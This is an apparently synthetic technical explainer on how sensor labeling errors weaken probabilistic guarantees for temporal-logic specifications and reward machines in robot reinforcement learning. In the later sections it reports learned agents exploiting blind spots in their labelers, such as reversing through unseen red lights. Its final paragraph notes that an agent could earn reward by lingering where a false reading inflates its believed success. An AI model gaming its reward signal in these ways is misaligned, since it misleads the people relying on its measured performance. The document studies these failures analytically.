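# How labeling errors affect probabilistic guarantees for temporal specifications

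## Labels, temporal specifications and how an error reaches the guarantee

A temporal specification is a requirement on how a system behaves over time, written precisely enough for a computer to check. Two examples for a robot are "never enter a wet area" and "eventually reach the door". Such requirements are used in formal methods, the part of computer science and control engineering that tries to prove that a system behaves as intended, or at least to bound the probability that it does. Checking the two examples requires knowing at each moment whether the floor is wet and whether the robot is at the door. A mathematical model includes these facts, but a real robot gets them from a moisture sensor, a camera or a neural network, all of which make mistakes. A probability computed from their output applies to the reported facts, and further argument is needed to derive a probability about the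 actual floor and door.

The running example is a delivery robot in an office building. It must never enter a wet area and must eventually reach a particular door. It has 200 seconds for the trip and takes one reading per second.

### Propositions, traces and formulas

An atomic proposition is a basic statement about the current moment that is either true or false. The robot needs two, *wet* ("the robot is in a wet area") and *door* ("the robot is at the door"). A labeling function maps each state of the world to the set of propositions that hold in it, so a dry stretch of corridor gets the empty set and a puddle gets {wet}. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, write this function as L: X → 2^AP, where X is the set of states, AP is the set of propositions and 2^AP is the set of all subsets of AP. The labeling function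 is correct by definition, but the labeler, which is the device or model that estimates it, can be wrong.

One run of the robot produces a sequence of labels, called its trace. Tumova and colleagues add a label only when the set of true propositions changes, but they also mention adding one for each map cell crossed or one at fixed time intervals. The robot here uses fixed intervals. This choice affects the arithmetic below, because a labeler that runs ten times a second has ten times as many chances to be wrong on the same trip as one that runs once a second, though a slower one can miss a puddle that the robot passes between readings.

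Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for properties of traces. It combines propositions with "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and two temporal operators. X φ, "next", requires φ to hold at the following step. φ₁ U φ₂, "until", requires φ₂ to hold now or at some later step, and φ₁ to hold at every step before that. Two more operators follow from these. F φ, "eventually", abbreviates *true* U φ, and G φ, "always", abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. The robot's task is then

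G ¬wet ∧ F door.

The order of G and ¬ matters. G ¬wet requires the robot to stay out of the water at all times, whereas ¬G wet only requires it to be out of the water at least once. The tutorial's sample formula has the order wrong. It contains ¬G epoxy for a robot that should stay off an epoxy floor, but by the tutorial's own definitions, a robot that is off that floor for even one step satisfies ¬G epoxy.

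### The probability of satisfaction

Wheels slip and people step into the way, so the same robot produces different traces on different days. The simplest model of this is a labeled Markov chain, which consists of a set of states, each with a label and a probability distribution over the next state. Given a starting state, the chain assigns a probability to every finite trace. The probability of satisfying a formula is the total probability of the traces of a given length that satisfy it. Bian and Abate (2017) write this as P[s ⊨ ψ] for a starting state s and a formula ψ in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*.

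In each state of a Markov decision process, the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the distribution of the next state. Fixing a policy, which is a rule for picking actions, turns the process into a Markov chain, so the probability of satisfaction is again a single number. In a partially observable Markov decision process, the agent sees only an observation whose distribution depends on the hidden state, and it has to act on the history of its observations. This is the realistic model for most robots. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car at an intersection, which has to infer the colour of the light and whether a pedestrian is present from noisy or obstructed cameras and laser scanners.

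A labeler can fail to detect a proposition that is true, or report one that is false. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) describes these errors using sensitivity, the probability of a detection when the proposition is true, and specificity, the probability of no detection when it is false. The probability that a given report is correct can differ greatly from both. In the paper's example, a robot moves on a grid of 108 cells, two of which hold a coffee machine, and the coffee sensor has sensitivity and specificity 0.99. When the sensor fires, the probability that the robot is at a coffee machine is only 0.65, because the two coffee cells contribute 0.99 × 2/108 ≈ 0.018 to the probability of a firing and the other 106 contribute 0.01 × 106/108 ≈ 0.010. The calculation also assumes, as Parac and colleagues state, that the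 probability of each proposition depends only on the output of its own sensor. A smeared lens that spoiled the readings for *wet* and *door* together would violate this assumption.

### Scoring a run and steering it

Engineers use labels in two roles, and an error does different damage in each.

In scoring, labels are used to judge a run after it has finished. For example, an engineer has logs of a thousand deliveries, a labeler marks each second of each log, and a program checks the formula against those labels. A wrong label can change the verdict but not the delivery. In steering, the robot acts on the labels as they arrive. If the labeler misses a puddle, the robot drives into it, and every later position, reading and decision differs from what would have followed a correct label. Many real systems use the same labeler for scoring and steering at once, which is the worst arrangement.

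Scoring is the easier case to analyse, because there is one run and it has two traces: the true one, from the labeling function, and the reported one, from the labeler. If every label in the run is right, the two traces are identical, and the formula holds on both or on neither. A run can therefore satisfy the formula on the reported trace and violate it in truth only if at least one label is wrong. It follows that

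P(true trace satisfies φ) ≥ P(reported trace satisfies φ) − P(at least one label is wrong).

The last term is usually unknown, but we can bound it because the chance of any of several failures is at most the sum of their chances (the union bound). If each of T labels is wrong with probability ε, the term is at most Tε. Here ε is the probability that at least one proposition in the label is wrong, so with two propositions that are each wrong with probability 0.001, ε can be as high as 0.002.

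Suppose the delivery robot's reported traces satisfy its specification with probability 0.97, and let ε = 0.001 and T = 200. How much the guarantee weakens depends on how the errors are distributed across a run.

| How the errors fall | Chance that a run contains a wrong label | Lower limit on true satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Never more than one in the same run | 0.20 | 0.77 |
| Independently at each step | 0.18 | 0.79 |
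| All 200 labels wrong together, or none | 0.001 | 0.969 |

The middle row comes from 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18. The bottom row describes something like a camera that starts up badly calibrated on one trip in a thousand and then mislabels everything. In all three cases, the average run contains 0.2 wrong labels and a test of single frames would measure an error rate of 0.001, so the frame-by-frame accuracy that developers normally publish does not distinguish them. Without evidence about how the errors depend on each other, the engineer has to use the top row, because only the union bound holds in every case.

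Bian and Abate prove a closely related result for two Markov chains, rather than one run with two traces. If the chains match each other's transitions at every step up to a tolerance ε, in a sense the paper makes precise, then the probability of any formula over k steps differs between them by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, the same expression as for independent errors, which is never more than kε. They also show that no smaller bound holds in general, using a chain that never reaches a certain label and a partner that reaches it with probability ε at each step. The same example applies to labelers. If the floor is always dry and the labeler reports "wet" independently with probability ε each second, the true probability of entering a wet area within k steps is zero, while the reported probability is exactly 1 − (1 − ε)^k.

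For a particular system, the bound can still be much larger than the actual error. In Bian and Abate's case study, a weather model for a holiday resort with ε = 0.001, the approximate model gives a probability of 0.365437 that two rainy days in a row will occur within three days, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.003. The exact probability is 0.365845, so the actual error is about a seventh of the bound. A label error matters only if it occurs at a step that affects whether the specification is satisfied, but the general bound treats every step alike.

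### Long and unlimited horizons

The guarantee weakens as the number of steps T grows. At ε = 0.001, the product Tε reaches 1 after 1,000 steps, which is under 17 minutes for the delivery robot, and from then on the bound gives no information. If the labeling errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − (1 − ε)^T, which grows a little more slowly, to 0.63 after 1,000 steps and 0.95 after 3,000. Spork, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations*, note that this formula "rapidly converges to 1" and is unsuitable for long horizons.

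A sharper proof would not help, because on an unlimited horizon the true and reported probabilities can differ by as much as 1. For example, a robot may circle a corridor forever and never go near the door. If each step has the same nonzero chance of a false "door" label, independently of the other steps, a false label eventually appears with probability 1. The labels then give F door probability 1, although its true probability is 0. Spork and colleagues show the same effect in a three-state chain. Any two of its states count as equivalent up to the tolerance ε, yet their probabilities of ever reaching the goal are 1/2, 0 and 1 for every ε above zero. The shared error in the bottom row of the table is not drawn anew at each step, so its effect stays at 0.001 however long the run lasts.

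When runs come to a natural end, a theorem due to Haesaert and colleagues, reported by Spork and colleagues, limits the loss to at most ε times the expected number of steps until the run either reaches the goal or enters a state from which the goal is unreachable. The modeler has to mark those unreachable-goal states with a separate label. Spork and colleagues show by example that this bound is also attained.

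The same reasoning works for labels. The delivery task can be rewritten without a deadline as ¬wet U door, "stay out of wet areas until the door", which is settled when the robot first gets wet or first arrives. If the chance of a wrong label is at most ε at each step the run reaches, the expected number of wrong labels up to that moment is at most ε times the expected number of steps. The chance of one or more wrong labels cannot exceed their expected number. With ε = 0.001 and an average trip of 80 steps, the loss is therefore at most 0.08. This bound is only useful if the expected number of steps is finite. If the robot can get stuck behind a closed fire door and wait there indefinitely, that number is infinite and the bound is again uninformative, unless the modeler counts being stuck as a failure that ends the run.

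### Which errors matter for which formula

Labeling errors can invalidate a guarantee only when they make a run that violates the formula appear to satisfy it. For a given formula, usually only one of the two types of error can do this, but the basic bound treats all errors as equally harmful.

A run that violates G ¬wet contains at least one truly wet step, and its reported trace looks clean only if the labeler missed every such step. False alarms make clean runs look bad, which wastes the operator's time and money but never hides a violation. For F door, a run that never reaches the door looks successful only if the labeler produced at least one false "door", while missed detections can only turn successes into apparent failures. The general rule follows from the operators' definitions and applies once every "not" has been pushed inward until it stands directly in front of a proposition.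 False alarms can then create a false pass where a proposition appears without a "not", and missed detections can where it appears with one. If a proposition appears both ways, either error can create a false pass. In G (request → F response), which requires every request to get a response, the dangerous errors are a missed request and a falsely reported response.

Knowing the direction of the error can make the guarantee much tighter. Let μ be the probability that the labeler misses the first wet step of a violating run. The labels then reveal at least a fraction 1 − μ of violating runs, so the true probability of violation is at most the reported probability divided by 1 − μ. If the reported probability is 0.03 and μ = 0.01, the true probability is at most about 0.0303. This bound does not depend on the number of steps in a run.

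But μ has to be the miss rate, which can be high even when the overall error rate is low. If the robot stands in water on one step in a thousand, a labeler that never outputs "wet" has an error rate of 0.001 and a miss rate of 1.

For "eventually", the risk of a false pass grows with the horizon. A run that never reaches the door can produce a false "door" at any step, so with a false-alarm rate of 0.001 and independent errors, it passes as a success with probability 0.18 after 200 steps. The remedy is to require more than one report. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) study monitors that evaluate a run as it unfolds and receive their labels through a faulty channel. The faults they model include lost, repeated and reordered labels, and they note that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory do sometimes arrive out of order. They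 prove that if the channel alters at most l labels, k + l reported occurrences of an event guarantee k real ones, and that no weaker condition on the reported trace is enough. When up to two labels may be wrong, a monitor therefore needs three reports of "door" to be certain of one real arrival.

Their theorem assumes a known number of altered labels, whereas an error rate gives only the probability of each number. With independent false alarms at a rate of 0.001 per step, the probability of at least two in 200 steps is 0.017, and of at least three 0.001. Requiring one more report cuts false passes by a factor of ten or more, provided the robot stays at the door long enough to collect the reports. Under the shared error in the table, requiring more reports does not help, because the bad trip produces 200 false ones.

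The same repair does not work for "never". If even one label may be wrong, any reported trace could have come from a run with a single wet step, and no stricter reading of the labels can rule that out. A guarantee for a "never" specification therefore depends on the miss rate, and anyone defending it needs evidence about how the labeler behaves in exactly the situations that the robot is supposed to avoid.

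### When the label steers

Once the robot acts on its labels, the quantity of interest becomes how much labeling errors can lower the probability of satisfying the specification. A designer typically computes this probability for a robot with perfect labels. If the robot made the same trip twice, with the same wheel slips and passers-by, once with perfect labels and once with the real ones, the two runs would be identical until the first wrong label and might differ completely afterward. The real robot's probability of satisfying the specification is therefore at least the designer's probability minus the probability of at least one wrong label, so the loss is again at most Tε.

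The refinements of the last few paragraphs do not carry over to labels that steer the robot. A false "wet" was harmless to G ¬wet when it only affected a score, but when it steers the robot it can cause a detour through a real puddle, or make the robot stop for good and miss the door. Li and colleagues saw some learning agents treat the most likely label at each step as certain, so any mistake carried forward into their estimate of how far the task had progressed. In a mining game these agents dug up iron pyrite and delivered it as gold, and in a driving game they reversed through red lights whose colour the camera did not show. Other agents kept probabilities but treated repeated looks at the same spot as independent evidence, which made them overconfident.

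When the same labeler both guides the robot and scores its runs, the miss rate μ is no longer a property of the sensor alone. Suppose the robot avoids every puddle it detects. It then enters only the puddles it missed, and if the cause of the miss persists, as a reflection might, the log will also show a dry floor. Because μ covers only the puddles the robot drives into, it may be close to 1 even if the sensor detects 99% of all puddles. The remedy is to score the runs with a labeler that does not miss the same puddles.

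One way to account for how labeling errors affect the controller's actions is to build the errors into the Markov chain that models the system. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) does this with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the labeler reports each class for each true class. The controller reacts to the reported class, so the probability of moving from one state to another is the sum of the matrix entries for all reports that would trigger that move. If the labeler reports a wet floor as dry 3% of the time and the controller drives on whenever the report is "dry", the chain contains a transition into the water with probability 0.03. The probability of satisfying an LTL formula on this chain already includes the effects of the errors, so no separate error term has to be subtracted, as long as the matrix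 is accurate for the states the robot visits.

That condition is easily broken, because the controller determines which states the robot visits. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) explains that, in control generally, data collected under one controller and used to build another come from a different distribution of observations. Any statistical bound has to account for this shift, with constants that nobody can measure in practice. *Perceive With Confidence* (2024) reports an example from a simulated navigation task. The experimenters kept the perception system fixed and changed only the weight the planner gives to the estimated cost of the remaining route, raising it from 1 to 10. For a system with conventional calibration, the misdetection rate rose from 54% to 64%, while collisions fell from 14% to 2%. An error rate measured under the old planner would have been wrong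 for the new one. It would also have been a poor guide to safety, since the planner with more misdetections had fewer collisions.

### Probability and confidence

In the statement "the robot satisfies its specification with probability 0.99, at 95% confidence", 0.99 is the fraction of the robot's possible trips that satisfy the formula. The 95% describes the procedure used to arrive at that figure. If many teams each ran the same kind of test on fresh data, at least 95% of them would state a correct limit on the robot's probability of satisfying the formula. More testing can raise the confidence or tighten the limit, but it does not improve the robot.

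If a robot completes 1,000 independent test trips without a violation, we can claim with 95% confidence that its violation probability is below 0.003, because a robot with a higher violation probability would complete all 1,000 without one less than 5% of the time. Claiming a probability below 0.00001 with the same confidence takes about 300,000 trips without a violation.

Some methods combine both kinds of uncertainty into a single probability. The most important is conformal prediction, which uses past errors to compute a bound that the next error stays within with a chosen probability 1 − δ. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents a basic version in which this probability is taken over the past data and the new run together. Once a team has collected its data, the bound may fail with probability greater than δ if that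 sample happens to be unrepresentative. The survey mentions a stricter guarantee that is conditional on the data already collected. The survey's notation can be confusing because it describes the conformal bound as valid with a confidence of 1 − δ, and elsewhere uses the same expression for the fraction of a system's behaviours that a statistical check covers.

Labeling error adds another quantity to estimate. If the labeler scores the 1,000 clean trips, the *reported* satisfaction probability is at least 0.997 at 95% confidence. If people then check 3,000 labels by hand, each from a different trip, and find no mistake, that supports ε ≤ 0.001, also at 95% confidence. Three thousand consecutive video frames would not support this bound, because they are nearly copies of each other. By the union bound again, both claims hold together with at least 90% confidence, and the true satisfaction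 probability over 200 steps is then at least 0.997 − 0.20, or about 0.80. Scoring another million trips with the same labeler would move the 0.997 towards 1 but would not change the 0.20. To reduce that, the team has to work on the labels. If people check every label of 300 complete trips and find no mistake, the chance that a trip contains any wrong label is below 0.01 at 95% confidence, regardless of the dependence between steps, and the lower bound on true satisfaction rises to about 0.99.

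## Reward machines when the labels are uncertain

A robot that must fetch a parcel and then take it to a door needs a memory, because the right action at the same spot in a corridor depends on whether it has already picked up the parcel. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that provides this memory. At each step, it reads one label, changes state if the label indicates progress or failure, and outputs a reward. Engineers use reward machines in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible.

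A wrong label can put a reward machine in the wrong state for a long time. If the labeler falsely detects the pickup, the machine moves to its "has parcel" state and stays there, and the robot heads for the door without the parcel.

### The machine and the gold-mining robot

Li and colleagues define a reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u₁, F, AP, δ_u, δ_r⟩. U is a finite set of states, u₁ is the initial state, F is a set of terminal states that end the task, and AP is the set of atomic propositions. Given the current machine state and a label, δ_u: U × 2^AP → U ∪ F gives the next state and δ_r: U × 2^AP → ℝ gives the reward for that step. The labeling function L: S × A × S → 2^AP labels transitions, where S is the set of world states and A the set of actions. A proposition can therefore describe an event, such as digging up gold, as well as a place. Engineers can write the machine by hand or translate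 it from a formula in some variants of LTL.

The current framework for reward machines with uncertain labels comes from this 2024 paper, which grew out of *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, a workshop paper by much the same team (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Both papers use the example of a mining robot that moves on a small grid and can dig. Four cells at the right-hand edge hold gold, two cells in the second column hold worthless iron pyrite, and a depot occupies the bottom-left corner. The robot must dig up at least one piece of gold and bring it to the depot.

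The machine for this task has two working states, "no gold yet" and "has gold". Digging in a true gold cell moves the machine from the first to the second, and reaching the depot after that gives a reward of 1. In the workshop version, any visit to the depot ends the episode, so a robot that arrives with pyrite has failed. The robot always knows its position and recognises the depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite. It has only a probability that each cell holds gold, and it assigns 0.6 to one of the pyrite cells.

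If a reward machine gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, a policy's expected total reward equals its probability of completing the task. In experiments, the two match less closely. For example, in the mining task, Li and colleagues discount rewards by a factor of 0.99 per step and subtract 0.02 for every move. Five extra moves add a penalty of 0.1, so a robot trained this way would not take a five-move detour that raised its chance of success by only 0.05.

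### A hidden machine state

With true labels, the robot could compute the machine state u exactly and choose each action from the pair (s, u), where s is its position. It would look for gold while u is "no gold yet" and go to the depot afterwards. With an uncertain labeler the robot no longer knows u. Li and colleagues prove that the task is then equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process whose state is the pair (s, u), with transition probabilities

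P′((s′, u′) | (s, u), a) = P(s′ | s, a) · 1[δ_u(u, L(s, a, s′)) = u′].

The indicator 1[·] equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The environment changes state according to its own transition probabilities, and the reward machine updates its state using the true label.

The labeler does not appear in this formula, so, by a further theorem, replacing it with a better or worse one does not change the optimal behaviour. The proof treats the labeler as a function of the history, meaning all observations and actions so far. An agent that remembers its history could compute the labeler's output itself, so the output adds no information. The theorem applies to a neural network that interprets images from the robot's own camera, but not to a better camera or an added moisture sensor, because these change the observations and therefore the problem.

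Access to the true labels does not help an agent that sees the full state of the world, because the labels are then a function of what the agent has already seen. It can help a great deal when the agent sees only part of the state. Li and colleagues describe a world that is in one of two states with equal probability, never changes, and looks the same either way. The agent receives a reward of 1 at each step if its action matches the state. Without labels it can only guess, and averages 1/2 per step. A single true label reveals the state, and the agent then receives 1 at every step.

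The mining robot sees its position, which is the only thing to observe, so its optimal policy is the same as that of a robot that recognises gold: go to a cell that really holds gold, dig once and return. It can learn this because training rewards only trips that bring back real gold, whatever the robot believed about the metal. The labeler affects how easily the agent finds such a policy. This matters a great deal, since agents that learned from their raw history, without any estimate of the machine state, made little progress in any of Li and colleagues' experiments.

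### Three ways to track the machine state

Li and colleagues split the agent into a tracker and a policy. The tracker turns the labeler's outputs into a belief ũ_t, a probability distribution over machine states at time t. The policy uses the history h_t and the belief to pick an action. The ideal tracker outputs Pr(u_t | h_t), the exact probability of each machine state given the history.

Besides helping with control, an exact belief over the reward machine's states would let an engineer estimate the probability of satisfaction without any true labels. Averaged over many runs, the final probability it assigns to the "task completed" state equals the true probability of completing the task, whatever policy produced the runs. If the tracker overestimates progress, this average is too high.

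The simplest tracker, called Naive, treats each predicted label as correct. It keeps a single machine state û and updates it by û_t = δ_u(û_{t−1}, M(h_t)), where M(h_t) is the labeler's best guess at the current label. In the mining example, a cell counts as gold if the labeler gives gold a probability of at least one half. This rule mislabels only the pyrite cell rated 0.6. If the robot digs there, Naive records that it has gold and cannot represent any doubt. The tracked state can be wrong only if some earlier label was wrong, so the bound Tε from the previous section also limits the chance of a wrong state. Researchers still use this approach. For example, *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) specifies tasks with reward machines and learns the labeler from hand-labelled trajectories. Parac and Ardon (2026) point out in *RM-VLM* that it treats the learned labeler's predictions as correct.

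Independent belief updating (IBU) works with probabilities instead. The labeler gives a probability M(h_t)[σ] to every possible label σ, and the tracker computes

ũ_t[u] = Σ_{σ, u′} 1[δ_u(u′, σ) = u] · ũ_{t−1}[u′] · M(h_t)[σ].

For each earlier machine state u′ and each label σ, the belief update multiplies the old belief in u′ by the probability of σ and adds the product to the new belief in the state the machine would enter. This is correct only if the current label is independent of whatever produced the old belief.

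Suppose the mining robot digs at a cell that it believes holds gold with probability 0.3. IBU sets the belief in "has gold" to 0.3. If the robot digs there again, IBU treats the labeling errors as independent and raises the belief to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. After k digs the belief is 1 − 0.7^k, which is 0.83 for five digs and 0.97 for ten. But all the digs at this cell share a single error, since if the first brought up pyrite, so did all the others. The correct belief therefore stays at 0.3 however often the robot digs.

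Temporal dependency modelling (TDM) avoids the problem by predicting the distribution over machine states directly from the history. On the mining grid, Li and colleagues implement it as a simple rule that applies the IBU update only the first time the robot digs at a cell. In larger worlds, where no such rule is available, they train a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of past inputs forward in time, on histories paired with the true machine state at each step. The predictor fits only one machine, so TDM needs new training data for each new task, and Li and colleagues add that some machine transitions may occur too rarely in that data for the network to learn them. By contrast, a labeler that recognises red lights can serve any task that mentions them, and Naive and IBU can even use a general vision-language model, as Li and colleagues tried with GPT-4o.

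### What consistency means

Li and colleagues compare the three trackers by a property they call consistency. A tracker is consistent if some ideal labeler would make it output exactly Pr(u_t | h_t) for every history.

| Tracker | What the labeler outputs | Consistent if the agent sees the full state | Consistent if it sees only part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | One label | Yes | Not in general |
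| IBU | A probability for each label | Yes | Not in general |
| TDM | A probability for each machine state | Yes | Yes |

The two negative results again use the unchanging two-state world. A proposition A is true in one of the states, and the machine switches permanently to a second machine state once A holds. As long as the agent learns nothing, the correct belief assigns probability 1/2 to each machine state. Naive cannot express this belief because it always commits to one machine state.

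For IBU, the proof uses a slightly modified environment in which each observation has a one-half chance of revealing the state. Suppose the first observation reveals nothing and the second shows that A is false. The belief in the second machine state should be 0.5 after the first observation and 0 after the second. But IBU moves belief only along the machine's transitions, and none leads back to the first state, so the belief stays at 0.5 or more whatever the labeler reports.

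A "yes" for consistency in the table means that a tracker could be exact with ideal inputs, but it doesn't limit the error of a tracker trained on real data. In a fully observed world, the ideal labeler makes no mistakes, so Naive and IBU get a "yes" without having to handle any errors. The mining grid is fully observed, yet IBU still rises from 0.3 to 0.97 there with the robot's actual labeler. TDM gets a "yes" everywhere because the definition allows its labeler to be the correct answer itself.

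### Reversing through red lights and staying out of the kitchen

Li and colleagues tested the trackers in the mining task and in three larger simulated domains.

- In Traffic Light, a car drives through an intersection to collect a package and then returns home. Collecting the package and getting home each pay 1, and running a red light brings a penalty that arrives only when the car gets home. The car can drive forwards or backwards, wait, or make a U-turn. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses into the intersection.
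- In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and may leave once three chores are done. Each chore needs doing with probability 2/3, independently of the others, and the robot cannot see which until it enters the kitchen. Leaving with the kitchen clean pays 1. Opening the kitchen door costs 0.05, as does each chore.
- In Colour Matching, a robot car receives the name of a colour, must touch the pillar of that colour and no other, and then enter a portal. The colours come from a set of 18, and touching a wrong pillar costs 0.2.

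They recorded 2,000 episodes of an agent acting at random in each of these three domains, for a total of 103,000 steps in Traffic Light, 397,000 in Kitchen and 3.7 million in Colour Matching. They attached the true labels and machine states to every step and trained the labelers for all three trackers on the same data. They then trained agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in eight runs per method. For comparison, they trained an "oracle" agent that received the true labels and a recurrent agent that had memory but no reward machine.

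TDM learned about as fast as the oracle and ended with similar rewards in every domain, while the recurrent agent made little progress. The results for Naive and IBU depended on how well their simplifications suited the task.

In Traffic Light, the Naive agent learned to reverse through the intersection regardless of the light. The light is red less than half the time, so the most likely label for an unseen light is always "no violation", and the tracker records no violations. In the previous section's terms, the labeler's miss rate for violations committed in reverse is 1. The true reward did punish these violations, but only when the agent arrived home. The IBU agent estimated the probability that it had run the light, and it learned to face the intersection and wait for green.

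In Kitchen, Naive did better than IBU, reversing their previous ranking. Outside the kitchen, the correct probability that a given chore is already done is 1/3. IBU treats each step in the foyer as a new, independent 1/3 chance that the chore is done, so its belief after t steps is 1 − (2/3)^t. After ten steps, it gives each chore a probability of 0.98 of being done, and all three together about 0.95. The correct figure for all three is 1/27, or about 0.04. The IBU agent wandered outside and often never entered. The Naive agent rounded 1/3 down to "not done", went in, saw which chores remained and did them. Its belief was also wrong, because it treated something likely as certain, but this error led it to enter the kitchen.

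All the agents in Colour Matching learned to solve the task, although only TDM tracked the machine state accurately on randomly generated runs. The labelers were least certain when the car was near the distance at which a pillar counts as touched, and a trained agent could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. An agent's behaviour can thus lead it away from situations where its labeler is weak, or into them, as with the reversing car.

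On the mining grid, the IBU robot dug repeatedly at the same cells. The TDM robot dug at several different cells before going to the depot, to raise its chance of having gold. The theorem on true labels implies that an optimal robot would not need to do this, because it would have learned from the rewards which cells have gold.

Two design choices limit how far these results apply to a deployed robot. First, in Traffic Light and Kitchen, Li and colleagues kept training the labelers on the agent's own experience while the agent learned. They did this to show that partial observability remains hard even with practically unlimited data and no shift between training and use, but a deployed robot has nobody to supply true labels for the places it visits. Second, TDM's beliefs were more accurate than the other trackers' in every domain, but that test used 100 episodes of random behaviour. Li and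 colleagues do not report the average accuracy of the beliefs at the end of runs by the trained policy, which an engineer would need to know to estimate the probability of success from the belief.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

In the work above, an engineer writes the reward machine in advance. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM for grid worlds. Prob-IRM learns the machine from noisy labels while it trains the agent. Parać and colleagues extended it to neural-network policies and continuous worlds in October 2026. The agent never sees the true labels, but it is told with certainty whether each episode has reached the goal, reached a dead end, or is unfinished. Parać and colleagues suggest that a human supervisor could provide this information, and they fix the rewards at 1 for a goal, −1 for a dead end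 and 0 otherwise.

The method starts by converting each sensor reading into a probability by Bayes' rule. If a sensor for an event fires, the probability that the event occurred is

sensitivity × prior / [sensitivity × prior + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prior)].

This rule gave the 0.65 for the coffee sensor in the previous section. The prior is the event's relative frequency in the environment, which is 2 in 108 for the coffee machines. A robot that has learned to walk to the coffee machine is there on far more than 2 in 108 steps, so 0.65 is probably too low for that robot.

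Each recorded run is now a sequence of probabilities, but a learner of logical rules needs definite examples. Prob-IRM therefore draws ten possible label sequences from each run, including each event with its computed probability, and passes them to ILASP, a program that learns logical rules from weighted examples. ILASP searches for the machine that minimizes its size plus the total weight of the examples it gets wrong. Sequences that turn up more often carry more weight, so leaving a rare one unexplained can add less to the score than adding a transition for what may be a sensor error. Prob-IRM also raises the weight of whichever outcome is rare, because an untrained agent hits many dead ends and reaches few goals. Without this correction, the first machine learned in one test task captured only what to avoid.

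The agent tracks its state in the learned machine by IBU. It does not train on true rewards. At each step it receives the increase in its belief that the machine has reached the accepting state u_A, minus the increase in its belief in the rejecting state u_R:

[ũ_{t+1}(u_A) − ũ_t(u_A)] − [ũ_{t+1}(u_R) − ũ_t(u_R)].

When the rewards are summed over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel. Apart from the starting values, the total is the agent's final belief in success minus its final belief in failure. The agent is therefore trained to maximise believed success.

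Because such rewards are rare early in training, Prob-IRM adds a shaping reward for partial progress. Each machine state u has a potential Φ(u), the number of machine states minus the length of the shortest path from u to the goal state u_A. The shaping reward is γΦ̃(ũ_{t+1}) − Φ̃(ũ_t), where Φ̃(ũ_t) is the average potential under the belief ũ_t and γ is the discount factor. For example, in a four-state machine with γ = 0.9, the average potential is 3 when the agent is certain that the machine is in a state one transition from the goal. If the belief then splits evenly between the goal (potential 4) and another state with potential 3, the average rises to 3.5 and the agent receives 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15.

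After each episode, Prob-IRM compares the final belief with the known outcome. When the average mismatch since the last update is large enough, ILASP learns a new machine and policy training restarts from scratch.

### How Prob-IRM performed

Parac and colleagues compared Prob-IRM with three alternatives. ISA learns the machine but treats the labels as correct. The second alternative is an agent with a correct handwritten machine and the same belief tracking as Prob-IRM, and the third is a recurrent PPO agent without a machine. The tasks came from a grid-based office, where the agent fetches coffee and mail or visits four locations in order, and from a continuous world of moving coloured balls, which the agent must touch in a given order. In the main experiments, only the sensor for the first required event was noisy, except in the task with both coffee and mail, where the sensors for both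 were noisy.

The experiments used "sensor confidence" levels of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where confidence is the probability that an event really occurred when the sensor reports it. Because events are rare, even an accurate sensor can have a confidence of only 0.8. With two coffee machines on 108 cells, a sensor needs a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.995 to reach that level. Such a sensor is wrong on about one step in 200, but one in five of its detections is false.

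Prob-IRM matched the handwritten machine in nearly all of these tests, though it often took longer because it first had to learn the machine. The exception was the four-location task at confidence 0.8, where one difficult set of maps lowered its average. ISA did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with noise. The recurrent agent never solved the office tasks reliably. In the ball world, it learned two tasks slowly and failed to learn the hardest.

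Further experiments show where the method weakens:

- At confidence 0.8, performance held for sequences of up to three locations, began to fall at four and dropped sharply at five. The chance that a successful run contains no labeling error shrinks exponentially with the length of the task, and ILASP needs enough clean successes to find the right machine.
- Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial sensors with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. These had an average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.94 for coffee but only 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for obstacles. Both Prob-IRM and the handwritten machine settled at suboptimal performance, with Prob-IRM slightly behind.
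- In the coffee task with every sensor noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten machine. The correct machine allows the task to finish in one step if coffee and office appear together, so at every step a little belief leaks into the accepting state. Over a long episode it adds up and can end the run early. The learned machine leaked more slowly.

The third result means the machine that describes the task correctly may not be the best one for an agent with a faulty tracker. An engineer who reads the learned machine as a description of the task may therefore be misled.

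Parac and colleagues acknowledge that their tracker has the flaw Li and colleagues found in IBU. In their example, an agent whose coffee sensor has fired pushes against a wall and stays in the same cell. After three identical readings, its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.96 without any new information. They report that the flaw had little practical effect in their experiments. But because the reward is a change in belief, an agent could in principle earn reward by staying where a false reading raises its belief in success.

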